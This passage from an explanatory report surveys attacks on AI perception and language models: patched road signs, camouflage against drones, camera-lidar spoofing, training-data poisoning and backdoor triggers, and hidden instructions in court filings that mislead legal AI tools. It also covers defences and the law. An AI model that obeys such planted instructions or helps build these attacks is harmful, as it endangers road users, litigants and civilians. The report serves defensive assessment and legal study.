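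The proof starts with an unaltered sign that the classifier labels correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. An attacker then adds a patch. A mask that hides the patch produces the same picture as it would on the unaltered sign, so the classifier gives the right answer whichever second mask the software adds. A mask that leaves the patch visible may give a wrong answer, but adding the mask that hides the patch corrects it. Every wrong answer therefore changes under at least one second mask, and the software uses this to choose the right one. The proof holds whatever the patch looks like, so knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker.

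If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the picture, the guarantee covers a patch up to about 12 centimetres across. It does not cover a larger sticker, two stickers far apart or a poster over the whole sign. It also applies only to the classifier, so it does not help if the detector misses the sign.

Many signs fail the test of 666 combinations and get no guarantee. The results for the larger of two classifiers show how much this depends on training:

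| | Ordinary training | Training on masked signs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs, no defence | 99.2% correct | 97.9% correct |
| Unaltered signs, with the defence | 96.1% correct | 93.7% correct |
| Signs with a patch, no defence | 76.6% correct | 80.7% correct |
| Signs with a patch, with the defence | 74.6% correct | 85.7% correct |
| Signs covered by the guarantee | 4.8% | 60.0% |

With ordinary training, the defence gave almost no guarantees and slightly reduced accuracy against real patches. With this training, none of the 651 speed-limit signs received a guarantee on the smaller classifier. The masks have to be larger than the patch, so a single mask can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80. Training on masked pictures teaches the classifier to use whatever remains visible.

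Saxena and colleagues designed the patches to fool the unprotected classifier, so the 85.7% does not measure resistance to a determined attacker. An attacker who knew about the defence might reduce the figure, but not below 60.0% while staying within the assumptions. The study was small, with 2,000 test pictures and one training run per model, and it used digital patches.

The defence also takes time. If one run of the classifier took a millisecond, all 666 runs would take two-thirds of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 9 metres.

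*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster method that needs only one round of masks. It claims guarantees for 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser using the same model. On an easier collection with only 10 categories, its figure is 99.0%, so a percentage measured on one set of pictures is a poor guide to the percentage on another. In any such proof, an assessor should also check that the masks cover every possible patch and that the rule for combining the answers can never select the attacker's label.

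A weaker guarantee, that the system will raise an alert if a patch changes its answer, is easier to provide. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which calls its method certified detection, reports certified accuracy only 0.5 to 5.8 points below ordinary accuracy for patches of about 2% on three collections, including the German signs. The car still needs a rule for what to do after an alert, and someone who wants to stop traffic could trigger alerts on purpose.

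### Checks across time and against maps

A vehicle can compare its current detections with recent ones. Sign memory in production cars works this way, which makes a real traffic sign harder to hide but a false one easier to plant.

Checks across time work less well against an object that looks wrong from the start. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) altered the colours of a simulated traffic cone and calculated how it would look in each picture as a car moved. One of the detection models they attacked, BEVFormer, keeps a memory of earlier camera pictures. The attack hid the cone in 71.3% of cases when that memory contained the normal cone and only the latest picture showed the altered one, and in 85.6% when the altered cone had been there throughout. The memory therefore gave some protection against a sudden change, such as projected light, but less against an object left in the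 road.

Distance also limited the attack on BEVFormer. In a further test, the model's average score for an altered cone was 0.07 at 6.5 metres but 0.60 at 10 metres, above the study's detection threshold of 0.3. A car might therefore detect the cone before getting close enough for the attack to work. Cui and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model, and did not build a physical cone.

Checking signs against a map can reveal that a known stop sign has disappeared or that the map doesn't account for a new speed limit. But somebody has to keep the map up to date, and it can't show whether a temporary sign is genuine or include objects placed in the road an hour ago. If cars update the map themselves, an attacker who can send false reports might corrupt the check.

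### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion helps when an attack on one sensor leaves another unaffected. Suppose a drone's camera detects 90% of plain trucks and its thermal sensor detects 80%, and each sensor's misses are independent of the other's. The chance that at least one sensor detects a truck is:

**1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 98%**

If paint cuts the camera's rate to 30% and leaves the thermal sensor at 80%, the chance becomes:

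**1 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 86%**

The camera now misses most trucks, but the two sensors together still detect 86% of them. The paint helps the enemy somewhat, raising the share of trucks that get past both sensors from 2% to 14%.

These figures assume that the drone responds when either sensor reports a truck. This rule increases false alarms. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes, at least one will do so on nearly 10%. If the drone responds only when both sensors report a truck, the paint cuts detection from 72% to 24%.

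The two sensors' misses may not be independent, because both can struggle with the same trucks, such as those under trees. Even if the camera missed every truck that the thermal sensor missed, the pair would still detect 80% of them. An attack that affects both sensors does more damage. If the crew also shielded the engine's heat and cut thermal detection to 40%, the pair would detect only 58%.

Researchers have already built objects that affect two sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shapes of objects such as traffic cones, because shape affects both a camera's picture and a lidar's echoes. In recorded driving scenes, the altered objects went undetected more than 91% of the time. A 3D-printed object went undetected by a real vehicle-mounted lidar in 107 of 108 frames, and by both sensors 85% to 90% of the time in a miniature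 test. In simulation, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal cone.

Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detection software, but objects designed for one fusion system also fooled others about 75% of the time. The results are good evidence that one object can defeat both sensors, but the collisions happened only in simulation.

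When Cui's team rebuilt this attack for newer fusion models, it succeeded in 72.5% of cases against one model but only 3.0% against another. Their own attack, which changed both colour and shape, succeeded in 100% of cases against the first model and 80.7% against the second. Testing the second model with only the older attack would have made it seem almost immune.

Some fusion models rely so heavily on one sensor that an attacker needs to fool only that one. In Cui's tests, changing only the camera picture lowered one model's average score for the cone from 0.54 to 0.05. The other model depended more on lidar. Cheng, Choi and colleagues also attacked fusion models through the camera alone in *Fusion Is Not Enough*. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that moderate distortion of the camera picture caused severe failures in camera-radar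 models. Attacks through lidar can also work. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes false lidar signals that fooled all eight perception algorithms tested, some of which also used cameras.

Adding a third sensor does not necessarily solve the problem, since *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents a single type of object that attacks lidar, camera and radar together. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of 48 studies, identifies a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree. Such a check should catch many attacks on a single sensor, but not false data that match across sensors. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added matching false cars and pedestrians to camera and lidar data, and the model accepted 85.5% of them. They inserted the data directly into recorded scenes, so the result does not show that an attacker could create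 the same illusion from the roadside.

An assessor should therefore test both sensors on the same attacked objects and count how many both miss. If the sensors miss 70% and 20% of trucks and their errors are independent, both should miss about 14 trucks in 100. A much higher number would show that multiplying the separate rates overstates the protection. The assessor should also design an attack against both sensors.

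### Controlling training data and the origin of models

Developers can limit poisoning and backdoors by restricting who may add training data and recording where each picture, label and model came from. They can also compare a model's digital fingerprint with the one provided by the supplier before installing it. These controls slow development and rule out some useful public data.

A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the file since the supplier recorded the fingerprint, but the model could already have been compromised by then. Inspecting the training data helps, but a small sample can miss a small amount of poison. If 100 of 100,000 training pictures are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the inspector still has to recognise it. Good records of where the data came from also do not help much against an enemy who paints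 a trigger on decoys, because the army's own drones filmed the decoys and the records are accurate.

The origin of the hardware also matters. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malware hidden inside a lidar unit, which an attacker activated with a signal from about 100 feet away. The researchers tested it on a tactical autonomous vehicle running unmodified production software, so a check on the origin of the driving software would have found nothing wrong. The malware could make the vehicle stop as if it had an ordinary fault, or delete an obstacle from the lidar data so that the vehicle hit it. The vehicle's cameras were working normally but did not prevent the collision.

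### Screening documents for hidden text

Software can screen a page for hidden text by comparing the text stored in the file with the text a reader would see. To get the visible text, it turns the page into an image and runs optical character recognition on it. It then flags text found only in the file, such as white text on a white background.

This method does not depend on the content of the hidden text, so it would probably have caught the false quotation planted in the vLex test. It does not catch instructions in ordinary visible type, and it may not catch tiny print that the recognition software can read but a person would overlook. It also raises false alarms, for example when a scanned page contains an old, inaccurate text layer.

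As with licence-plate alerts, even a very accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when hidden instructions are rare. Suppose one filing in 1,000 contains them, and the screen catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of honest filings. Out of 100,000 filings:

- 100 contain hidden instructions, and the screen flags 99 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the screen flags 999 of them.

Of the 1,098 filings the screen flags, only 99 (9%) contain hidden instructions. A court that punished everyone the screen flagged would punish about ten honest filers for each dishonest one, so a person must check each flag. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 92 hours, far less time than reading every filing.

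Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last 1% of hidden instructions. The hand checks in the study of 196,682 resumes imply that its method wrongly flagged about 0.14% of honest resumes. If a court's screen had the same false-alarm rate, about 41% of the filings it flagged would actually contain hidden instructions. But court filings vary more in format than resumes, so a court would have to measure its own false-alarm rate.

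A court could also give the language model only the visible words. This removes white text whether or not somebody hid it deliberately, so the court need not accuse anyone. However, text-recognition errors may change a name or number, and the model may lose links and the layout of tables.

The Jones Walker analysis on Mondaq points out that most AI policies cover checking the model's output but not the document it was given. It advises buyers to ask what a tool strips from an uploaded file, what it flags and whether it records those flags. Such a record would let a lawyer find out later whether somebody had dismissed a warning.

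### Separating instructions from data in language models

Developers can mark documents as material to analyse, and train a language model to follow the user's request when text in a document conflicts with it. This takes little effort and can stop simple attacks, but the separation is only learned behaviour, and an attacker may find a way around it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks bypassed a dozen language-model defences.

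A safer approach is to limit what the model can do after it has read an untrusted document. For example, a court's tool could extract only names, dates and a claim type from a fixed list. A hidden instruction might still make the model choose the wrong claim type, but it could not make the tool send an email or display a false login page. The tool would be less useful because it could not write free-form summaries. The Jones Walker analysis similarly recommends ranking tools by what they can execute instead of what they can read.

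The same principle applies to a car that uses a vision-language model, as in Mobileye's separate check on each proposed manoeuvre.

### Human review

Human review works only if people see the material the software got wrong. It therefore catches false targets better than missed real ones, and a lawyer checking an AI summary also needs the original document.

Reading a random sample of what the software passed can reveal common errors but easily misses rare ones, as in document review. In the example of the 100,000 filings, if the screen stopped catching anything, a sample of 300 would have only about a 26% chance of including a filing with hidden instructions. Court staff could find the fault much faster by regularly submitting test documents that contain hidden text.

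People also need enough time to respond. A clerk may have days to examine a flagged filing and an officer may have minutes to examine a distant target, but a driver may have less than a second to correct a swerve. Reviewers who see ten false alarms for every real one may start dismissing flags without looking closely.

### Matching defences to the setting

The choice of defence also depends on how quickly someone can repair it after an attacker gets past it. Judging roughly from RAND's estimates for military software, developers could plausibly update a drone's model in days or weeks if they already have enough pictures of the new camouflage.

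A carmaker has to check that a change does not make the whole vehicle less safe, and may need a regulator's approval. Some cars may never receive the change, as the older cameras in McAfee's speed-limit test suggest.

Updating a forensic program changes only future analyses. A person convicted on its output would have to get the case reopened, and experts could repeat the analysis only if someone had kept the original data. Laboratories should therefore store those data with a record of which software version they used.

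| Defence | Self-driving cars | Military systems | Evidence and legal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Limited value if it adds everyday errors | More useful, because enemies disguise many targets | Useful for forgery detectors, but forgers can adapt |
| Certified patch defence | Small stickers on signs, if the computer is fast enough | Little use against paint over a whole vehicle | Little use for documents |
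| Checks across time and maps | Good against brief attacks, weaker against lasting ones | Useful for tracking, but moving targets are not on maps | Compare a record with earlier copies or other cameras |
| Sensor fusion | Useful if one attack cannot fool every sensor | Thermal sensors help against paint | Compare the output with separate evidence, such as phone records |
| Control of data and model origin | Needed for models and sensors | High priority, especially for public models and captured footage | Needed for training labels in document review |
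| Document screening and limits on language models | Limit what written commands can make the car do | Screen captured documents and limit what the model can do | High priority wherever a model reads an opponent's documents |
| Human review | Usually too slow in a moving car | Good against false targets, poor against missed ones | Essential for flags, and should include the original document |
| Time to update | Slower than a drone; older cars may never get the update | Days or weeks, if suitable pictures are available | Software may change quickly; a past conviction stands unless a court reopens the case |

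## Legal duties, offences and the law of war

Some developers have a legal duty to defend their systems against deliberate attacks, though many of these duties are new and some do not apply yet. Attackers mostly face older laws on traffic, property and computers, but much of the same deception is lawful in war.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it performs. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Prompt injection through hidden instructions in a document would fit that description, though the article does not name it.

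Article 15 sets no pass mark, so an assessor cannot use it to decide whether an attack success rate of 1% or 10% is acceptable. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons compliance has been harder than expected.

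The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15, were due to apply six days later. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Until those dates, a buyer can write Article 15's requirements into a contract, but a regulator cannot enforce them. A large company that breaches them can then be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

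The Act covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. How it treats a system depends on who uses it and what for:

| System | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Deepfake detector that police use to assess a recording | High-risk, because it evaluates the reliability of evidence |
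| Tool that helps a judge research facts or law, or apply the law to a case | High-risk, unless it does only a narrow or preparatory task |
| Face recognition that identifies people in street footage | High-risk |
| Document-review or research tool that a private law firm uses | Usually not high-risk |
| Licence-plate reader | Not high-risk merely because it reads plates |
| Sign recognition in a car | Left mainly to vehicle type approval |
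| Target recognition used only by an army | Outside the Act |

The rules leave a gap for law firms, because the research assistant that displayed a false login page would probably not count as high-risk if only private lawyers used it.

For high-risk tools, the Act also requires technical documentation and automatic logs, which could help an expert work out whether someone attacked the tool. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* argues that courts should presume a tool's output inadmissible if the documentation is missing. This presumption would give developers a strong reason to keep good records, but the Act does not require it.

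The military exemption covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force used an army's drone software to search for a suspect's car, the exemption would not cover that use.

An authority must approve a car model before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. Article 15 does not apply to cars directly, but the European Commission must take it into account when it writes vehicle rules for AI safety components. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience. A carmaker might therefore argue that a feature that only displays the speed limit is not a safety component, even though a wrong display could lead a driver to speed.

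### Whether vehicle rules require tests with altered signs

No major vehicle cybersecurity rule or standard expressly requires a test with altered signs. The most important is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. It works in stages:

- The carmaker obtains a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the way it manages cybersecurity.
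- For each type of vehicle, it carries out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protects the vehicle against the risks it finds and tests the protections.
- The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.
- After approval, the carmaker monitors attacks and reports on them at least once a year. The vehicle must also provide data that help experts analyse an attack.

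An annex lists threats that every assessment must cover. These include interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, but the example given is a magnet placed near a gearbox sensor. Some of the annex's remedies would not help with road signs, such as the requirement that a vehicle verify that digital messages are authentic, because a metal stop sign carries no digital signature.

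An authority has good grounds to ask a carmaker about altered road signs, but the regulation does not oblige it to demand a test. The risk assessment must consider "any other relevant risk", and researchers have fooled production cars with altered signs. A UN working party also noted that the annex should not become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Summary of Vehicle Cyber Security Workshop* (2022). A carmaker could argue that a sticker on a sign is outside the regulation, which defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", although a camera is an electronic component.

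ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, describes how to do such an assessment. The carmaker identifies what could be harmed, works out how an attacker might do it, and rates the damage and the difficulty. One method rates difficulty by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need, much like the threat models described earlier. An attack with a simple sticker would rate as easy on most of these, but the standard leaves the choice of tests to the carmaker.

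ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It addresses errors in a model's output and the evidence that a model is robust enough for its role, but it does not prescribe a test with altered signs either. Both documents are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority, Gao reviewed Regulation 155, ISO/SAE 21434, the UN rules on automated lane keeping and the EU rules on fully automated vehicles, and found that none dealt adequately with adversarial attacks on perception. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but a demanding authority could still require tests under the general duty to assess risks. An assessor should ask for the carmaker's risk assessment and check whether it considered altered road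 signs and, if it dismissed them, why.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved new rules for driverless vehicles in June. The United Nations (2026) received one of them, a draft regulation on automated driving systems, on 28 July. Countries have six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before 2027. A companion regulation requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, as well as a documented safety case, but the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) does not mention altered signs.

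The United States does not take part in the UN type-approval system, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary, but the safety regulator can require a recall if a weakness amounts to a safety defect.

### Tampering with signs and vehicles

A prosecutor usually does not need a special AI law to charge someone who alters a road sign. California, for example, prohibits defacing an official sign or attaching any material to it without authority, so adding even a small piece of tape can be an offence. It also prohibits unofficial signs in view of a highway that imitate official ones or try to direct traffic. This second prohibition could cover a placard with instructions for a vision-language model, even if it is not attached to an official sign.

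In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere intentionally with traffic signs or a vehicle, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years. The court must also consider what the accused knew, so the defence that a sticker looked like harmless graffiti would be weak for an attacker who had already tested it on the car's software.

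The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly shifts responsibility for an authorised self-driving car's behaviour from the person in the driving seat to an authorised company. While the car drives itself, that person is immune from most offences arising from how it drives. If an altered sign makes the car drive through a junction without stopping, the regulator can therefore ask whether the company should have prepared for that attack. The company may commit an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

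### Whether deceiving a sensor is computer misuse

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. It also prohibits knowingly transmitting information or a command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a system.

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues asked how anti-hacking laws apply to attacks on machine-learning models. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign does not log in to the car or change its software, but the altered sign sends information to the car's camera and causes a false reading. A prosecutor could argue that the sticker is a transmission and the false reading is damage. Calo and colleagues argued that such attacks may force lawmakers and courts to reconsider what counts as hacking.

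A broad reading, in which any misleading input counts as damage, would cover too much. It might make wearing make-up to avoid face recognition a computer crime. A narrow reading would treat equally dangerous attacks differently. Breaking into a car's software to make it miss a stop sign would be hacking, but using a sticker to do so would not. The narrow reading is safer for ordinary people, and it leaves few dangerous road attacks unpunished because traffic laws already cover most of them.

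The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be easier to apply. One of its offences covers an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" by someone who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. The offence does not require access to the computer. A prosecutor could argue that placing a sticker on a sign to make a car misread it is such an act, though a defendant could reply that the act relates to the sign and not the computer.

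Courts can also act against attacks in legal work without a computer-crime law, as the Connecticut judge did when punishing a litigant for hidden instructions.

### Obscured plates

Several US states wrote their licence-plate laws with cameras in mind. Florida prohibits any coating or material on or around a plate that interferes with the ability to record its details. A clear sticker could therefore be illegal there even if people can still read the plate. California restricts the sale and use of products that stop electronic devices from reading plates.

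These laws concern the plate, so they probably do not cover a patterned wrap that hides the rest of the car from a detector. But a driver who also covered the windows, as in the Def Con test, could break visibility laws. A person who used the wrap to commit a burglary would face the usual burglary charges.

### Legal risks for researchers

A researcher who queries a company's model thousands of times, or extracts a copy of it from a camera, may use much the same methods as an attacker. *Research summary* (Narayanan, 2020) describes an analysis by Kumar and colleagues of how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might apply to such work. At the time, US courts disagreed about whether people exceeded their authorised access to a computer by using it for an improper purpose, such as one that broke the terms of service. Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to choose a narrower reading of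 the Act, which would discourage less research.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain. This makes it harder to prosecute a researcher simply for querying a public model in a way its owner dislikes. But the case did not concern the Act's separate offence of causing damage, which could still apply to someone who poisons a model that learns from its users.

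Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and researchers may also face claims over contracts, copyright or trade secrets. Researchers who buy the device they test may still face some of these risks, because its software may come with a restrictive licence.

Good intentions do not make it lawful to alter an official sign on a public road. Researchers can avoid most of the danger to themselves and others by printing their own signs, using cars they own or have permission to test, and working on a closed site. They should also get legal advice before extracting a model or publishing it.

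### Reviewing weapons before use

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains many of the rules on how states may fight. Its Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify any tests or require the state to publish the result.

Even so, a review that ignored deception would be weak. The law prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, and a drone that identifies plain trucks accurately might still strike any bus with stripes on it. A model retrained on new footage may also behave differently from the one the lawyers reviewed.

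The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policies. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Tests must show that the weapons work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. This comes closer to requiring tests against adaptive attacks than any of the vehicle rules do, although the directive sets no acceptable failure rate. It covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a language model that just summarises reports.

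### Paint that hides a truck

Article 37 of the Protocol allows ruses of war, such as camouflage and decoys, but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means making the enemy believe that the law protects someone or something, in order to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is a standard example. Price (2020) traces the rule to ideas of honour between fighters and to written codes of the 19th century.

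Paint that stops a drone from detecting a military truck is therefore lawful camouflage, like green paint that hides the truck from a person. The paint does not lead an enemy to believe that the law protects the truck. An army may also test many patterns and choose the one that works best against a particular detector.

The answer is less clear if the paint works because the model labels the truck as civilian. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, distinguishes an army that deliberately produces a protected label from one that only wants to avoid the label "soldier" and does not care which label the model gives instead. Intent to abuse legal protection would be much harder to prove in the second case. The crews of the striped Russian trucks, for example, may not know what label a Ukrainian drone gives their trucks.

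### A tank that registers as an ambulance

Painting a red cross on a tank is illegal even if nobody is deceived, because Article 38 separately prohibits misuse of the emblem. The dispute is about a pattern that means nothing to people but makes a drone's model classify the tank as an ambulance.

Kwik (2024) preferred the view that perfidy requires a deceived human, because a machine does not believe anything and only carries out its programming. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator saw the label "ambulance" and cancelled the strike. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), Velenczei considered it unclear whether deceiving a fully autonomous system could meet the conditions for perfidy.

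In June 2026, Kwik and Velenczei joined Samuel White in taking the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The enemy's AI classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. The three accept that the AI did not believe or trust anything, but argue that it still relied on the signal in the way that matters, because it held back an otherwise lawful attack.

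They also point out that the narrow view would penalise armies for obeying the law. The more reliably a weapon spares ambulances, the easier it is to exploit, so an army might program its weapons to ignore medical signals, which would put real ambulances in greater danger.

This is the better argument about the purpose of the rule, but the wording favours the narrow view. Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and the statute of the International Criminal Court requires judges to resolve ambiguity in the definition of a crime in favour of the accused. A state could therefore breach the Protocol on the broader view, but a court might still hesitate to convict the person who designed the pattern.

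Even on the broader view, the crew of a tank disguised in this way would violate Article 37 only if they used the pattern to kill, injure or capture someone, for example by getting close to enemy soldiers and then killing them. Using it only to retreat would not be a violation. Investigators would also need evidence that the army knew what label the pattern produced, such as records of tests on a captured drone.

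### A civilian bus that registers as a tank

An army that puts a pattern on a civilian bus so that an enemy drone will destroy it is, in Kwik's view, attacking civilians through the enemy's weapon. This would violate the Protocol's ban on attacking civilians and could be a war crime. The conduct is at least as serious as perfidy but does not count as perfidy, because the pattern makes the bus look like a target and not like something the law protects.

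Responsibility is harder to assign if the army only wants the drone to waste ammunition and does not care whether it hits a bus or a tree. The Oslo Manual, a non-binding guide that legal experts published in 2020, addresses similar interference by hackers. Under the manual, a hacker takes on an attacker's duties if they intend the weapon to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If they merely foresee indiscriminate strikes, those duties stay with the weapon's user, but the interference may still breach the general duty to take care to spare civilians.

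Kwik goes further and argues that foreseeing the harm should be enough. The drone's user may be unable to notice the pattern before the strike, so the army that created the pattern is sometimes the only party that can protect the passengers. On this view, an army that corrupts training data months in advance is less likely to count as the attacker than one that triggers a backdoor beside a crowded road, because the first army cannot foresee where the enemy will use the model and has much less control over what happens.

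In either case, the drone's user must still take feasible steps to verify targets and monitor its weapons for signs of tampering. A commander might reasonably fail to predict the first strike on a patterned bus, but a second strike would be much harder to justify if the drones kept flying without any new check.
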